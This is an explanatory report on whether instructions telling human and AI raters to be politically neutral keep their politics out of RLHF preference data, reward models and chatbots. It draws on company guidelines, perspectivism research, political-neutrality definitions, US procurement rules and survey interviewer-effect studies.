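# Do neutrality instructions keep raters' politics out of AI preference data?

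## How do human ratings train an AI model?

AI chatbots learn how to answer partly from people's judgements of which of two answers is better. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which gives it fluency and a great deal of knowledge but does not by itself make it helpful. All training after that is called post-training, and one of its main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Companies pay raters (many papers call them annotators or labellers) to compare answers and record which they prefer. These records, known as preference data, shape what the chatbot later writes.

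Some of the answers concern politics, and the people who judge them have political views. Companies often give these raters a neutrality instruction, a written direction to keep their own views out of their judgements or to favour no political side. Following a single comparison through the whole process helps show what such an instruction has to counteract.

### One comparison, from prompt to chatbot

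Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the United States should raise its federal minimum wage. *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (Shibu, 2025) reports that researchers at Stanford University put a version of this question to 24 AI models. The chatbot produces two answers. Answer A opens with the workers whose pay would rise and the families who would escape poverty, and reaches job losses in its last sentence. Answer B opens with the job losses and ends with the higher pay. Both are accurate by the estimates in *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, an online tool from the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses legislation for the US Congress. The office estimates that an increase would raise the earnings of most low-wage workers and lift some families out of poverty, but leave other low-wage workers jobless.

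A rater reads the prompt and two answers, then clicks the better one. Some companies also ask how much better it is. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but training used only which answer the rater preferred, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (current to 2026). Developers like comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. If two answers about the minimum wage are both accurate, the rater has to choose between them on some other basis.

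The best-known public account of the method is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how the company built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the system to imitate and then ranked answers the system produced. They ranked between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

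People cannot judge every answer a chatbot writes during training, so developers use a reward model to predict raters' judgement. A reward model is a language model that developers have altered to produce a single number instead of text. It learns from preference data to score any answer, including answers no rater has seen.

The link between scores and clicks is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. In words, the probability that answer A beats answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

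$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and the logistic function is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives A about a 73% chance, and a lead of two gives it about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. The formula can also be used to estimate the difference in scores from raters' choices. If raters choose A 62% of the time, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 0.62/0.38, or about 0.49.

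Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the answer the rater chose. Reducing that penalty raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score. The change is large when the model had favored the rejected answer and small when it had already assigned the chosen one a 95% probability.

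This calculation does not include the rater's reason for choosing a response. Someone who chose A because it was clearer and someone who chose it because they want higher wages leave identical records. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* makes the broader point that one score has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture.

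In the last step, the reward model replaces the raters. The chatbot answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty helps keep the chatbot close to the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. If answers like A score higher than answers like B, the chatbot will open with the pay rise more often, and how much more often depends on how strongly the training favors high scores.

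The same work offers a hint that written instructions to raters can affect the final model's behaviour. InstructGPT hedged too much, sometimes offering several possible answers to a question that had one fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instruction to reward humility about what one knows had led raters to favour answers that hedged, and that the reward model had learned this preference. Their explanation was not an experimental result, but a neutrality instruction would have to work through the same steps.

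Many developers now use a shortcut called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains the chatbot directly on the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry formula still applies, but an answer's score is now how much the chatbot's probability of writing it has changed from that of a fixed earlier version, so no separate reward model is necessary.

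### Where a rater's politics could enter

The obvious place is an openly political prompt. In a March 2026 poll of 1,000 registered US voters, Napolitan News Service's *Voters Disagree on Whether Minimum Wage Hike Reduces Jobs* (2026), 56% of Democrats but only 33% of Republicans thought raising the minimum wage mattered more than increasing the number of entry-level jobs. Answers A and B differ in just this emphasis. A rater could sincerely find one of them better organised when what appeals is the order of priorities. (Voters are not raters, of course, and a poll question is not a comparison of two texts.)

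Politics could also enter through judgements of harm, offence or truth on contested subjects, even when the questions sound apolitical. Besides choosing between answers, OpenAI's contractors marked whether an answer gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected group. The same poll found a party split on a question of fact. Republicans said by 61% to 23% that raising the minimum wage reduces the number of jobs, while Democrats said by 44% to 26% that it does not. Research doesn't easily settle the question for raters, since CBO notes that many studies find little or no effect on employment and many others find substantial losses. A rater who tries in good faith to ignore politics and pick the more truthful answer may still pick along party lines. I think most discussions of neutrality give this too little attention because they tend to focus on raters who knowingly favour a side.

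*(Correction: please strike the last sentence of the paragraph above. It is garbled, and no source supports its claim about "most discussions".)*

Everyday prompts are the least obvious place for raters' politics to enter the data. They make up most of the work. For InstructGPT, 45.6% of prompts asked the model to generate text, and controversial subjects came up only occasionally. Lambert warns that raters' tastes in length and formatting can pass into the finished model. If left-leaning and right-leaning raters liked different styles, their ratings of a cover letter could differ along political lines in a way no rater would think to suppress. This remains a conjecture. *HumT DumT* (2025), a study of how human-like chatbots sound, found that people preferred a less human-like tone, with no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with AI. It did not list politics among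 those traits.

### Rating gap, lean and leak

A rating gap is the difference between how left-leaning and right-leaning raters judge the same item. For example, if 70% of left-leaning raters and 30% of right-leaning raters chose Answer A, the rating gap would be 40 percentage points.

A lean is a systematic tilt towards one political side. A pool of raters, a dataset, a reward model or a chatbot can have one. If 80 of every 100 raters are left-leaning, the pool leans left. Answer A then wins 62% of the comparisons, instead of the 50% it would win with an evenly split pool, so the dataset leans left too. A reward model that fits these data scores A about 0.49 higher than B.

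Now suppose the company gives the same pool a neutrality instruction and the gap falls by half, to 60% against 40%. Answer A still wins 56% of the time and scores about 0.24 higher. This remaining advantage is a leak, meaning that raters' politics have affected the reward model's scores despite the instruction.

The gap between left- and right-leaning raters doesn't determine whether the data leans. An evenly split pool may have a wide gap and still produce balanced data, while a pool made up entirely of left-leaning raters has no gap to measure and gives A 70% of the wins. High agreement among raters is therefore weak evidence of neutrality. OpenAI's training raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but we can't tell from that rate whether they shared a political lean.

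Raters also misread, get tired and click the wrong button. These random errors favor each answer about equally, so they average out as ratings accumulate. If two answers are equally good, chance will usually leave answer A's share between 40% and 60% with 100 independent ratings, and between 49% and 51% with 10,000. More ratings measure a lean more precisely but don't reduce it. If the pool's underlying rate of choosing A is 62%, 10,000 ratings will put A's share very close to 62%. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each, so random errors have to average out across many similar comparisons.

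In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that combining ratings recovers the signal when raters understand the criteria alike, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort them. In two datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency ran in a particular direction rather than at random. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These results make it risky to assume that inconsistencies cancel out in a large dataset, but they are not evidence of a political lean, since inconsistency is different from partisanship.

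### The question and the evidence

AI systems now do much of the rating that people used to do, reading the answers and recording which is better. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that this is much cheaper than human feedback and that early studies found it performed about as well or better. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, researchers used Qwen 3 235B as the judge and tested the resulting data on a Bradley-Terry reward model and with DPO. Nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI ratings used to train the latest chatbots. An AI rater can also have a political lean, and a developer can put a neutrality instruction in its prompt, so whether such instructions keep politics out of the data is a question for AI raters as well as human ones.

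This report asks whether a company that tells raters to leave their politics out keeps those politics out of the preference data, and so out of the reward model and the chatbot. Lambert says it is still an open question whether raters follow instructions or their own values, and describes the link from data to a model's behaviour as largely unaudited.

Researchers could test neutrality instructions directly by giving them to a random half of a pool of raters, training one reward model on each half's choices, and comparing the models' scores. No one appears to have published that experiment, so the available evidence is indirect. Survey research measures whether interviewers affect people's answers even when trained to stay neutral. Experiments on people who label text can show whether instructions change their judgements, though the tasks may differ from comparing chatbot answers. The mathematics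 of reward models shows how large a political lean a given gap in ratings would produce. Political audits measure the lean of reward models and finished chatbots, but raters are only one of its possible causes.

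## What are raters told about politics, and what does "neutral" ask of them?

Companies have worded their neutrality instructions in several ways, so anyone testing the instructions would first have to choose a wording. Some tell raters what to do with their own opinions, while others describe the answer the company wants. Raters who faithfully follow different wordings can choose different answers. The publicly known instructions come from research papers, company posts and leaks. They show what companies asked for, which may differ from what raters did.

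### What companies have told their raters

Raters in early research were given broad directions. OpenAI told the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT to make sure the answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and its researchers settled hard cases with them in a shared chat room, according to passages that Coyne quotes. In its 2022 work on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic mostly let raters "interpret these concepts as they see fit", because it wanted to test a training method, not define the concepts. Neither wording helps a rater whose politics affect what seems harmful. A rater who thought an answer about border enforcement was cruel could mark it down as harmful and still be following instructions.

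OpenAI became more explicit in February 2023, after users complained that ChatGPT was politically biased. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), it said that it gave its "reviewers" (its word for raters) written guidelines, which were explicit that reviewers "should not favor any political group". It called any biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features". Some of the guidance was as general as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics", and staff met reviewers every week to answer questions about it. OpenAI did not assume that its instruction had solved the problem. It promised clearer instructions on the pitfalls of bias, and it was working on a way to publish aggregate demographic information about its reviewers, since it saw them as another potential source of bias.

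Alongside the post, the company released the part of its guidelines on politics. Kopytoff (2023) reported in Fortune that on a touchy subject such as racism, ChatGPT was supposed to offer the viewpoints of others and not "judge one group as good or bad". The website techyes reproduces more of the text. The assistant should not affiliate with one side, such as a political party. If a user asks for an argument for using more fossil fuels, it should supply one "without qualifiers". The guidelines made an exception for ideas and actions that had led to massive loss of life, such as genocide and slavery. The assistant could describe historical figures' arguments for these but could not make such arguments in its own voice.

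Those lines are about how the assistant should write. A rater who dislikes fossil fuels learns from them which answer to prefer, but not how to set that dislike aside. The sentence about not favouring any political group comes closer to an instruction about the rater's own conduct.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its raters a different mixture. BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke* is a repost of an investigation by Business Insider, whose reporters reviewed internal documents and talked to seven current and former employees. A training document told the company's "tutors" to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in the answers of its chatbot, Grok. One sample prompt asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people. The onboarding documents also had rules that a supporter of either party might accept, as CBS News reported. Grok was not to "impose an opinion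 that confirms or denies a user's bias", and it was to avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

Directions of this sort can produce a lean even if every individual correction is fair. Suppose tutors see 100 answers that slant left and 100 that slant right. Because they are watching for the first sort, they catch 80 of the left-slanting answers and only 50 of the others. Seventy slanted answers survive, and 50 of those slant right. (These numbers are invented, and the reporting does not establish how tutors applied the document.)

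Since 2024 OpenAI's main public text on the subject has been its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The company intended the first draft to serve "as guidelines for researchers and data labelers", according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Reveals Internal Rules for ChatGPT* (2024). Its defaults included "assume an objective point of view" and "don't try to change anyone's mind", as *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* recounts. The October 2025 edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), cautioned that the public version may not include every detail and that the company's production models did not yet fully reflect it. Outsiders therefore can't be sure that the public text contains everything raters read.

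OpenAI's broader statements about neutrality have also shifted. In January 2025 it removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a policy proposal for the US government (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*, 2025). That October it declared that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argued that the research paper behind this statement revealed something different from what its talk of objectivity suggested. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* lists neutrality among the values the company is building into ChatGPT and says people should be able to explore controversial ideas without being steered toward a worldview. These statements don't specify how a rater should choose between two answers.

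### One immigration prompt, three choices

There are roughly three kinds of neutrality instructions. A company can tell raters to ignore their own views, to prefer the answer that favours no side, or to apply the company's written rule. Real instructions often combine these.

Imagine that a user writes, "Give me an argument for cutting legal immigration," and the chatbot produces three answers:

- The plain answer makes a competent case for the cut and stops.
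- The two-sided answer makes the same case, then gives equal space to the case against.
- The thorough answer makes the best-reasoned case of the three, with the most evidence, and closes with a paragraph warning that many economists dispute its claim about wages.

Three raters can each be neutral as their instructions define it and still choose different answers. A rater told to ignore personal views will judge the answers on their ordinary merits and may well choose the thorough one. A rater told to prefer the answer that favours no side should choose the two-sided one, since the others argue mainly in one direction. A rater applying OpenAI's 2023 rule about fossil fuels to immigration should choose the plain one, because the user asked for an argument and the rule called for giving it without qualifiers.

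The kinds of instruction also differ in how much they let raters' politics influence their judgments. Telling raters to ignore their views allows a lot of influence. A rater who wants less immigration may find the closing paragraph of the thorough answer preachy, while one who wants more may find it honest. As with the minimum wage, both can sincerely believe they are judging quality.

To follow an instruction to favour no side, a rater has to know what the sides are. The two-sided answer compares cutting immigration with keeping it at its present level. If the current political dispute is between cutting immigration and expanding it, that answer leaves out the case for expansion. Raters will probably notice such an omission more readily when the missing view is their own.

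A written rule leaves raters the least room for judgement on this prompt, but still leaves some. Suppose the user had asked for an argument for deporting everyone who is in the country illegally. One rater might treat that as an ordinary policy request. Another might think of historical mass expulsions and apply the exception for actions that led to massive loss of life. The rule also gives its author a great deal of influence. If the author's politics shaped the rule, a reward model could lean politically even if the raters kept their own politics out and did just what the company asked.

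The wording of the prompt matters too. Had the user asked, "Should the United States cut legal immigration?", OpenAI's guideline against taking sides would have pointed to the two-sided answer, and so would an instruction to favour no side. An experiment that used only questions of that sort could miss the difference between the two instructions. (Whether any of them narrows the rating gap is a matter for the experiments on raters, later on.)

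### Whose judgement is the rater giving?

A company has to decide what it wants from raters before it can decide whether they should leave their politics out. Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues that developers rarely make this clear, and distinguishes three roles that raters can play.

The first is extension, in which designers don't have time to judge every answer, so they hire people to judge as they would. The designers can overrule a rater who disagrees with them. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when selecting contractors, they counted it against applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A natural question for a rater in this role is "Which best fits company policy?"

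A neutrality instruction fits extension well, because under extension raters apply the designers' judgement rather than their own. If the designers want answers that favour no party, a rater's party loyalty is an error, just as an interpreter's own opinions would be an error in a translation. The designers are entitled to ask raters to keep that loyalty out of their ratings, and they are responsible for the result.

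In the second role, raters provide evidence. They know something the designers don't, so the designers have reason to take the raters' judgements seriously even when they disagree with them. The evidence may be about a fact, such as whether an answer gets a medication dose right, or about what a community believes, such as whether people find a phrase offensive.

On factual questions, telling raters to ignore their own views can help if it gets them to consult research instead of following party loyalty. Telling them to favour no side is riskier, because one side is sometimes right, and a rater who rewards balance will then reward a less accurate answer. xAI's rule against claiming that both sides have merit when they do not addresses this problem, but someone still has to decide which questions it applies to.

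When a company is collecting community beliefs, asking raters to be neutral can remove the information it paid for. If it wants to know whether Americans find an answer about refugees offensive, and it has recruited a sample of Americans, their unfiltered reactions are the data. Setting aside personal opinions does make sense, however, when the company uses belief elicitation, which means asking raters how they think other people would judge an answer, because a rater's own opinion then interferes with the estimate.

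In Coyne's third role, authority, raters' judgements count because of who the raters are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", a random or representative group of the public whose decisions bind the designers whether or not those decisions are correct. A rater working alone doesn't have this authority, and a group has it only if the designers have agreed to be bound.

If raters serve as representatives, asking them to set aside their politics is odd, as it would be with legislators. Coyne doesn't discuss neutrality instructions by name, but calls it "flatly inconsistent" to mix authority, where raters' judgments count in their own right, with extension, where raters apply the designers' judgments. Choosing raters because they agree with the designers, training them on worked examples and overruling them when they stray all suppress the independence that gives them authority. A neutrality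 instruction likewise suppresses a representative's political views.

This conflict is awkward for companies because Coyne recommends the authority role for political controversy. One example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer, but thinks refusing to give it raises an issue of democratic legitimacy that the public should help to settle. For style, by contrast, Coyne would let the designers decide. So companies have the strongest reasons to issue neutrality instructions on the same subjects where, if Coyne is right, raters should be speaking for themselves.

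One solution is to let the public decide the rule and have raters apply it. Coyne describes a version in which a representative outside body writes principles and an AI system judges answers by them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a smaller step, in which the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with its Model Spec and adopted changes where the two differed. Raters applying a rule made with the public in this way could follow a neutrality instruction without betraying anyone they represent. But the survey was only advisory. Coyne warns that companies that advertise public or expert judgement while keeping control can appear to hand over responsibility that they still hold.

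Coyne points out that raters told to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether their role is to apply the company's standard, the community's or their own. Adding "be neutral" to the instructions doesn't specify which standard to use. Different raters will guess differently, and the preference data will mix all three.

### When is disagreement an error?

Neutrality instructions are easiest to justify if political differences between raters are mistakes, but many researchers now think these differences can be valid for at least some tasks. They hold that datasets should record who disagreed instead of reducing everyone's ratings to one verdict. This position is usually called perspectivism.

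Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, distinguishes two kinds of disagreement among raters. The first arises because categories overlap, the material is incomplete, the response form is too restrictive or some raters are less competent, and better guidelines and design can reduce it. The second follows raters' partisanship, race or gender and reflects real differences in how they evaluate the same thing. For this kind, Sirotkina recommends keeping the full spread of judgements and predicting each group's response separately. On a factual task, though, treating plain mistakes as perspectives may preserve noise. Sirotkina also regards the boundary between the two kinds as a continuum, with both often present in a single item.

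Answers about immigration show how quickly questions of fact and questions of value mix. A rater who approves an answer that misstates the number of visas issued last year has made an error that anyone can check. If a rater thinks an answer gives too little weight to the families of refugees, or to workers who compete with new arrivals, nobody can look up whether that judgment is right. A claim such as "immigration lowers wages" falls between these cases, because there is research to consult but people also differ over which workers and which years matter.

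To show that group differences can be predicted, Sirotkina trained a classifier on about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 US adults. The classifier estimates which groups will see a new image more favourably. Developers could plausibly model political disagreement among raters in a similar way, instead of trying to remove it with instructions. We can't infer from this how large the disagreement would be over chatbot answers, because rating one's feelings about a photograph is a different task from choosing the better of two texts.

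A standard reward model can't represent this kind of disagreement. If raters are evenly split between two parties and choose along party lines, the two answers get equal scores, just as they would if the raters had no preference and chose at random. To tell these cases apart, a company has to record raters' political views along with their choices.

The reply to perspectivism is that a product must still give one answer. A chatbot asked about immigration can't just print the distribution of raters' opinions, and if it did, presenting the subject as a matter of opinion would itself be an answer. Even researchers who want to preserve dissent accept this. Gordon and colleagues' 2022 method lets a developer specify which groups of raters decide an outcome and in what proportions. They wrote, in a passage Coyne quotes, that no classifier can please every user and that "we have to make a choice".

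Customisation weakens this reply a little. In its 2023 post, OpenAI said it planned to let users adjust ChatGPT's behaviour within limits, but warned that too much customisation would produce systems that amplify people's existing beliefs. Most people probably never change a default, though, and someone has to choose it. Recording disagreement is still useful because the company can learn who will object to each possible choice, and it would know less about this if it had told its raters to hide their politics.

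### What would a neutral answer be?

So far, the meaning of "neutral" has depended on the instruction. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025), a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, rejects several simpler definitions and then proposes one that researchers can measure.

Accuracy isn't enough for neutrality, because a writer can mislead with true facts. Both answers about the minimum wage were accurate, after all. Neutrality also can't mean having no effect on what people believe. Stray describes an experiment by Potter and colleagues in early 2024, in which conversations with several chatbots made people more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. A developer could train that effect away by penalising every shift in voting intention, but this would reward the system for hiding good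 arguments, or even lying, whenever the truth might change someone's mind. Whether the shift toward Biden shows bias therefore depends on whether better arguments or manipulation caused it.

Under Stray's own definition, maximum equal approval, the best answer to a controversial question is the one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, provided that the same percentage of each side approves. Researchers measure this by surveying people on each side. Stray compares the idea to a quantitative version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

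An invented example shows how maximum equal approval differs from a vote. Suppose 95% of left-leaning people and 35% of right-leaning people think one answer about immigration treats their side fairly, while a second answer gets 60% from each side. In an evenly split pool, the first answer has 65% approval overall and the second has 60%. In a pool that is 80% left-leaning, the first has 83% and the second still has 60%. The first answer has higher overall approval in both pools, even the balanced one, but the second ranks higher under maximum equal approval regardless of how many people from each side are in the pool.

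Approval on the two sides will rarely be exactly equal, so the definition needs interpreting. A third answer might have 70% approval on the left and 64% on the right, which fails a strict requirement of equality. But Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which suggests comparing answers by approval on their less satisfied side. On that reading the third answer wins, since 64% is more than 60%. A developer would have to decide how much inequality to accept in exchange for higher approval on both sides.

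Under this definition, nobody asks people to suppress their politics. A conservative reports whether the answer is fair to conservatives, and a progressive does the same for progressives. If both followed an instruction to ignore their own views, their ratings would no longer show whether each side finds the answer fair. The developer must combine the responses even-handedly, and some training methods are now designed to do this. The approach depends on knowing which side each person is on, and on people saying candidly whether an answer is fair to them rather than rejecting fair answers to get one that favours them.

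Stray's process has other weaknesses. Somebody must decide what the sides are and who belongs to them, which is hard for immigration, where employers, trade unions, border towns and immigrants don't divide neatly into sides. If many people on one side hold a false belief, they may withhold approval from any answer that corrects it. Stray concedes that the process won't always give an ideal result and defends it as a democratic default for when we lack more specific knowledge.

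A more general objection is that full neutrality is impossible, however it is defined. An answer about immigration has to leave out some considerations and put others first, where they get more attention. It also has to call some immigrants "illegal", "undocumented" or something else, and there may be no term that both sides regard as plain description. Declining to answer helps whichever side benefits when the subject isn't discussed. Even deciding that a topic is controversial, and so deserves two sides, can be a political choice.

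The objection seems right, but it doesn't make all answers equally partisan. The answer with 95% approval from one side and 35% from the other is measurably more partisan than the one with 60% from each, and a company can reduce that difference. Raters can therefore approximate neutrality, and an instruction can be judged by how far it moves them toward a stated target. If the instruction is only "be neutral", it has no stated target, so nobody can check how close the raters came.

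### What US government rules require

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which directs US agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in outputs unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily see them.

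The exception for prompts appears to make the plain answer acceptable in the immigration example, because a user who asks for an argument for cutting immigration has prompted for a one-sided text. The order's only named example of a dogma comes from one side of American politics, much as xAI's list of things to look for did. Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, left the example out when he restated the principle in guidance to agencies that December. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, included it in a first draft of its contract terms and then dropped it, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

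The guidance concentrates on disclosure. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request at least four things from a vendor: an acceptable use policy; a summary of the model, system or data; resources for users; and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies that want more can ask about training activities that affect factual accuracy, the model's standing instructions, and bias test results. Vought also advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

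Raters are not on Vought's list. An agency could presumably ask how a vendor instructed its raters when asking about training, but the vendor can meet the minimum requirements without disclosing any of those instructions or anything about the raters' politics.

Agencies have turned the guidance into contract terms of varying strictness. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires contractors to ensure that an AI system does not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour. They must also test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible. For example, an evaluator might ask for one argument for more immigration and one for less, then check whether the model puts equal effort into both. If the government finds material and systematic bias, the contractor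 must fix it at no extra cost.

GSA has loosened its language. Its June 2026 draft still required contractors to follow the unbiased AI principles. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version mostly drops that term, along with a ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government keeps the right to run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The terms took effect on October 19, 2026, and a formal rulemaking is still to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

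These rules differ in how they treat political bias that comes from raters. The executive order forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments. A company that told its raters to be neutral but still got a reward model with a political lean could plausibly reply that it had intended neutrality. That defense would be weaker under the Energy Department's terms, which concern how the system behaves by default, whatever the developer intended. But prompt pairs test only the finished system. If a chatbot failed, the department would know that it had a political lean and could demand a fix, but would not learn whether the raters had contributed.

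## What does survey research show about interviewers told to be neutral?

For decades, polling organisations have trained interviewers to be neutral by reading questions as written, keeping their opinions to themselves and recording only what people say. Researchers have repeatedly checked whether interviewers' views affect the data anyway. Their studies are the longest-running test of a neutrality instruction, but the comparison with raters is limited because the two jobs differ.

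In 1929 the sociologist Stuart Rice reported that interviewers had interpreted the lives of homeless men through their own beliefs. One interviewer, a supporter of Prohibition, tended to blame drink for the men's poverty, while another, a socialist, tended to blame industrial conditions. The men's own explanations tilted the same way as their interviewer's, which Rice called "contagious bias". *Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey* (Beullens and Loosveldt, 2016) cites Rice's report as an early example of interviewer bias.

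### Expectations as well as opinions

In 1947 the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) at the University of Chicago began a large research programme on interviewers. NORC's *Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect* (1953) describes the programme's aims as finding out what makes interviewers' results go wrong and testing whether selection, training, supervision or better questionnaires could control these errors.

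The traditional explanation for interviewer bias was that interviewers let their ideological views slip or nudged the results towards them. NORC's researchers argued that interviewers' expectations mattered too. An interviewer who expects most people in a neighbourhood to support a candidate may hear a vague answer as support, whichever candidate the interviewer prefers. Telling interviewers to leave their politics out addresses their own opinions but doesn't correct for these expectations.

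Some studies suggested that interviewers' expectations influenced the answers they recorded, but the evidence was mixed. In a 1942 experiment, Stanton and Baker had five professional interviewers test which geometric symbols 200 students remembered seeing. They gave the interviewers a partly false answer key, and the recorded answers shifted towards the key. Two other researchers repeated the experiment and found no shift. During the 1948 presidential campaign, student interviewers in Columbus, Ohio, predicted how people would answer five questions before asking them. The results tended to match the interviewers' predictions on four of the five questions, but only one of the differences was statistically significant by itself.

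Another NORC experiment is closer to rating AI answers, because the interviewers coded answers that already existed and could not influence what anyone said. Staff placed the answers in misleading contexts and measured how far the interviewers' coding of them shifted.

Shared expectations can also make results look more reliable than they are. NORC gave the example of 541 airmen in Britain's Royal Air Force who had each seen two psychiatrists. The first psychiatrists diagnosed an anxiety state in 397 of the men and the second in 389, but the two disagreed about the diagnosis of 19% of the men. Random errors that cancel out could produce this pattern, but NORC pointed out that it could also arise if the psychiatrists expected the same proportion of anxious patients. In that case, the similar totals would not be evidence that either was right. Shared expectations could likewise lead two batches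 of preference data to favour left-leaning answers equally often.

### How much one interviewer's answers have in common

An interviewer effect is the part of the variation in survey answers that depends on who did the interviewing. Researchers usually measure it with the intra-interviewer correlation, written ρ (rho):

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interviewer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{interviewer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

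The top of the fraction is the variation between interviewers, and the bottom is that variation plus the variation among people who had the same interviewer. ρ is 0 when knowing who asked the questions doesn't help predict the answers, and 1 when everyone who talks to a given interviewer gives the same answer. A value of 0.02 means interviewers account for 2% of the variation.

That sounds negligible, but it adds up when each interviewer collects many answers. The statistician Leslie Kish expressed the loss of information as a design effect, the factor by which such clustering multiplies the variance of an average. Schnell and Kreuter (2005), in *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects*, give the formula, in which *m* is the number of answers per interviewer:

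$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

If 20 interviewers collect 500 answers each and ρ is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.02, or 10.98. The 10,000 answers then carry as much information as about 911 independent ones (10,000 / 10.98).

The same arithmetic applies to raters. If 20 raters supply 10,000 ratings of two equally good answers and ρ is 0.02, chance will usually leave answer A's share between roughly 47% and 53%, instead of the 49% to 51% expected from independent ratings. Asking the same 20 people for more ratings would barely help. However many they gave, the total could never carry more information than 1,000 independent ratings, which is 20 divided by 0.02. Two hundred raters giving 50 ratings each would do much better, with a design effect of 1.98 and the information of about 5,050 independent ratings. This matters for a project like InstructGPT, with its small pool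 of contractors. (The calculation assumes that a rater's tendency pulls every rating the same way. Real preference data mix political prompts with recipes and cover letters, so the loss would vary by subject.)

Values around 0.02 are realistic for surveys. *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) reports values from 0.001 to 0.20, and occasionally higher, with medians typically below 0.02. Beullens and Loosveldt give a usual range of 0 to 0.05 but note much higher values in some countries in the European Social Survey, a large face-to-face survey.

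Researchers disagree about whether opinion questions are more prone to interviewer effects than factual ones. *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* pooled nine American surveys and, according to its abstract, found few differences between the two. It also found that estimates from a single survey, with 30 to 40 interviewers, were unstable. *New publication by Ádám Stefkovics, Anna Sára Ligeti et al* (2025), from the Hungarian research group RECENS, summarises a much larger analysis of 29,330 correlations from 984 questions in 28 countries. That analysis found that attitude questions and other non-factual questions were especially susceptible, as were questions late in the interview. The larger study deserves more weight, but it used face-to-face interviews, in which interviewers often work in a single area, so some apparent interviewer effects may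 be differences between neighbourhoods.

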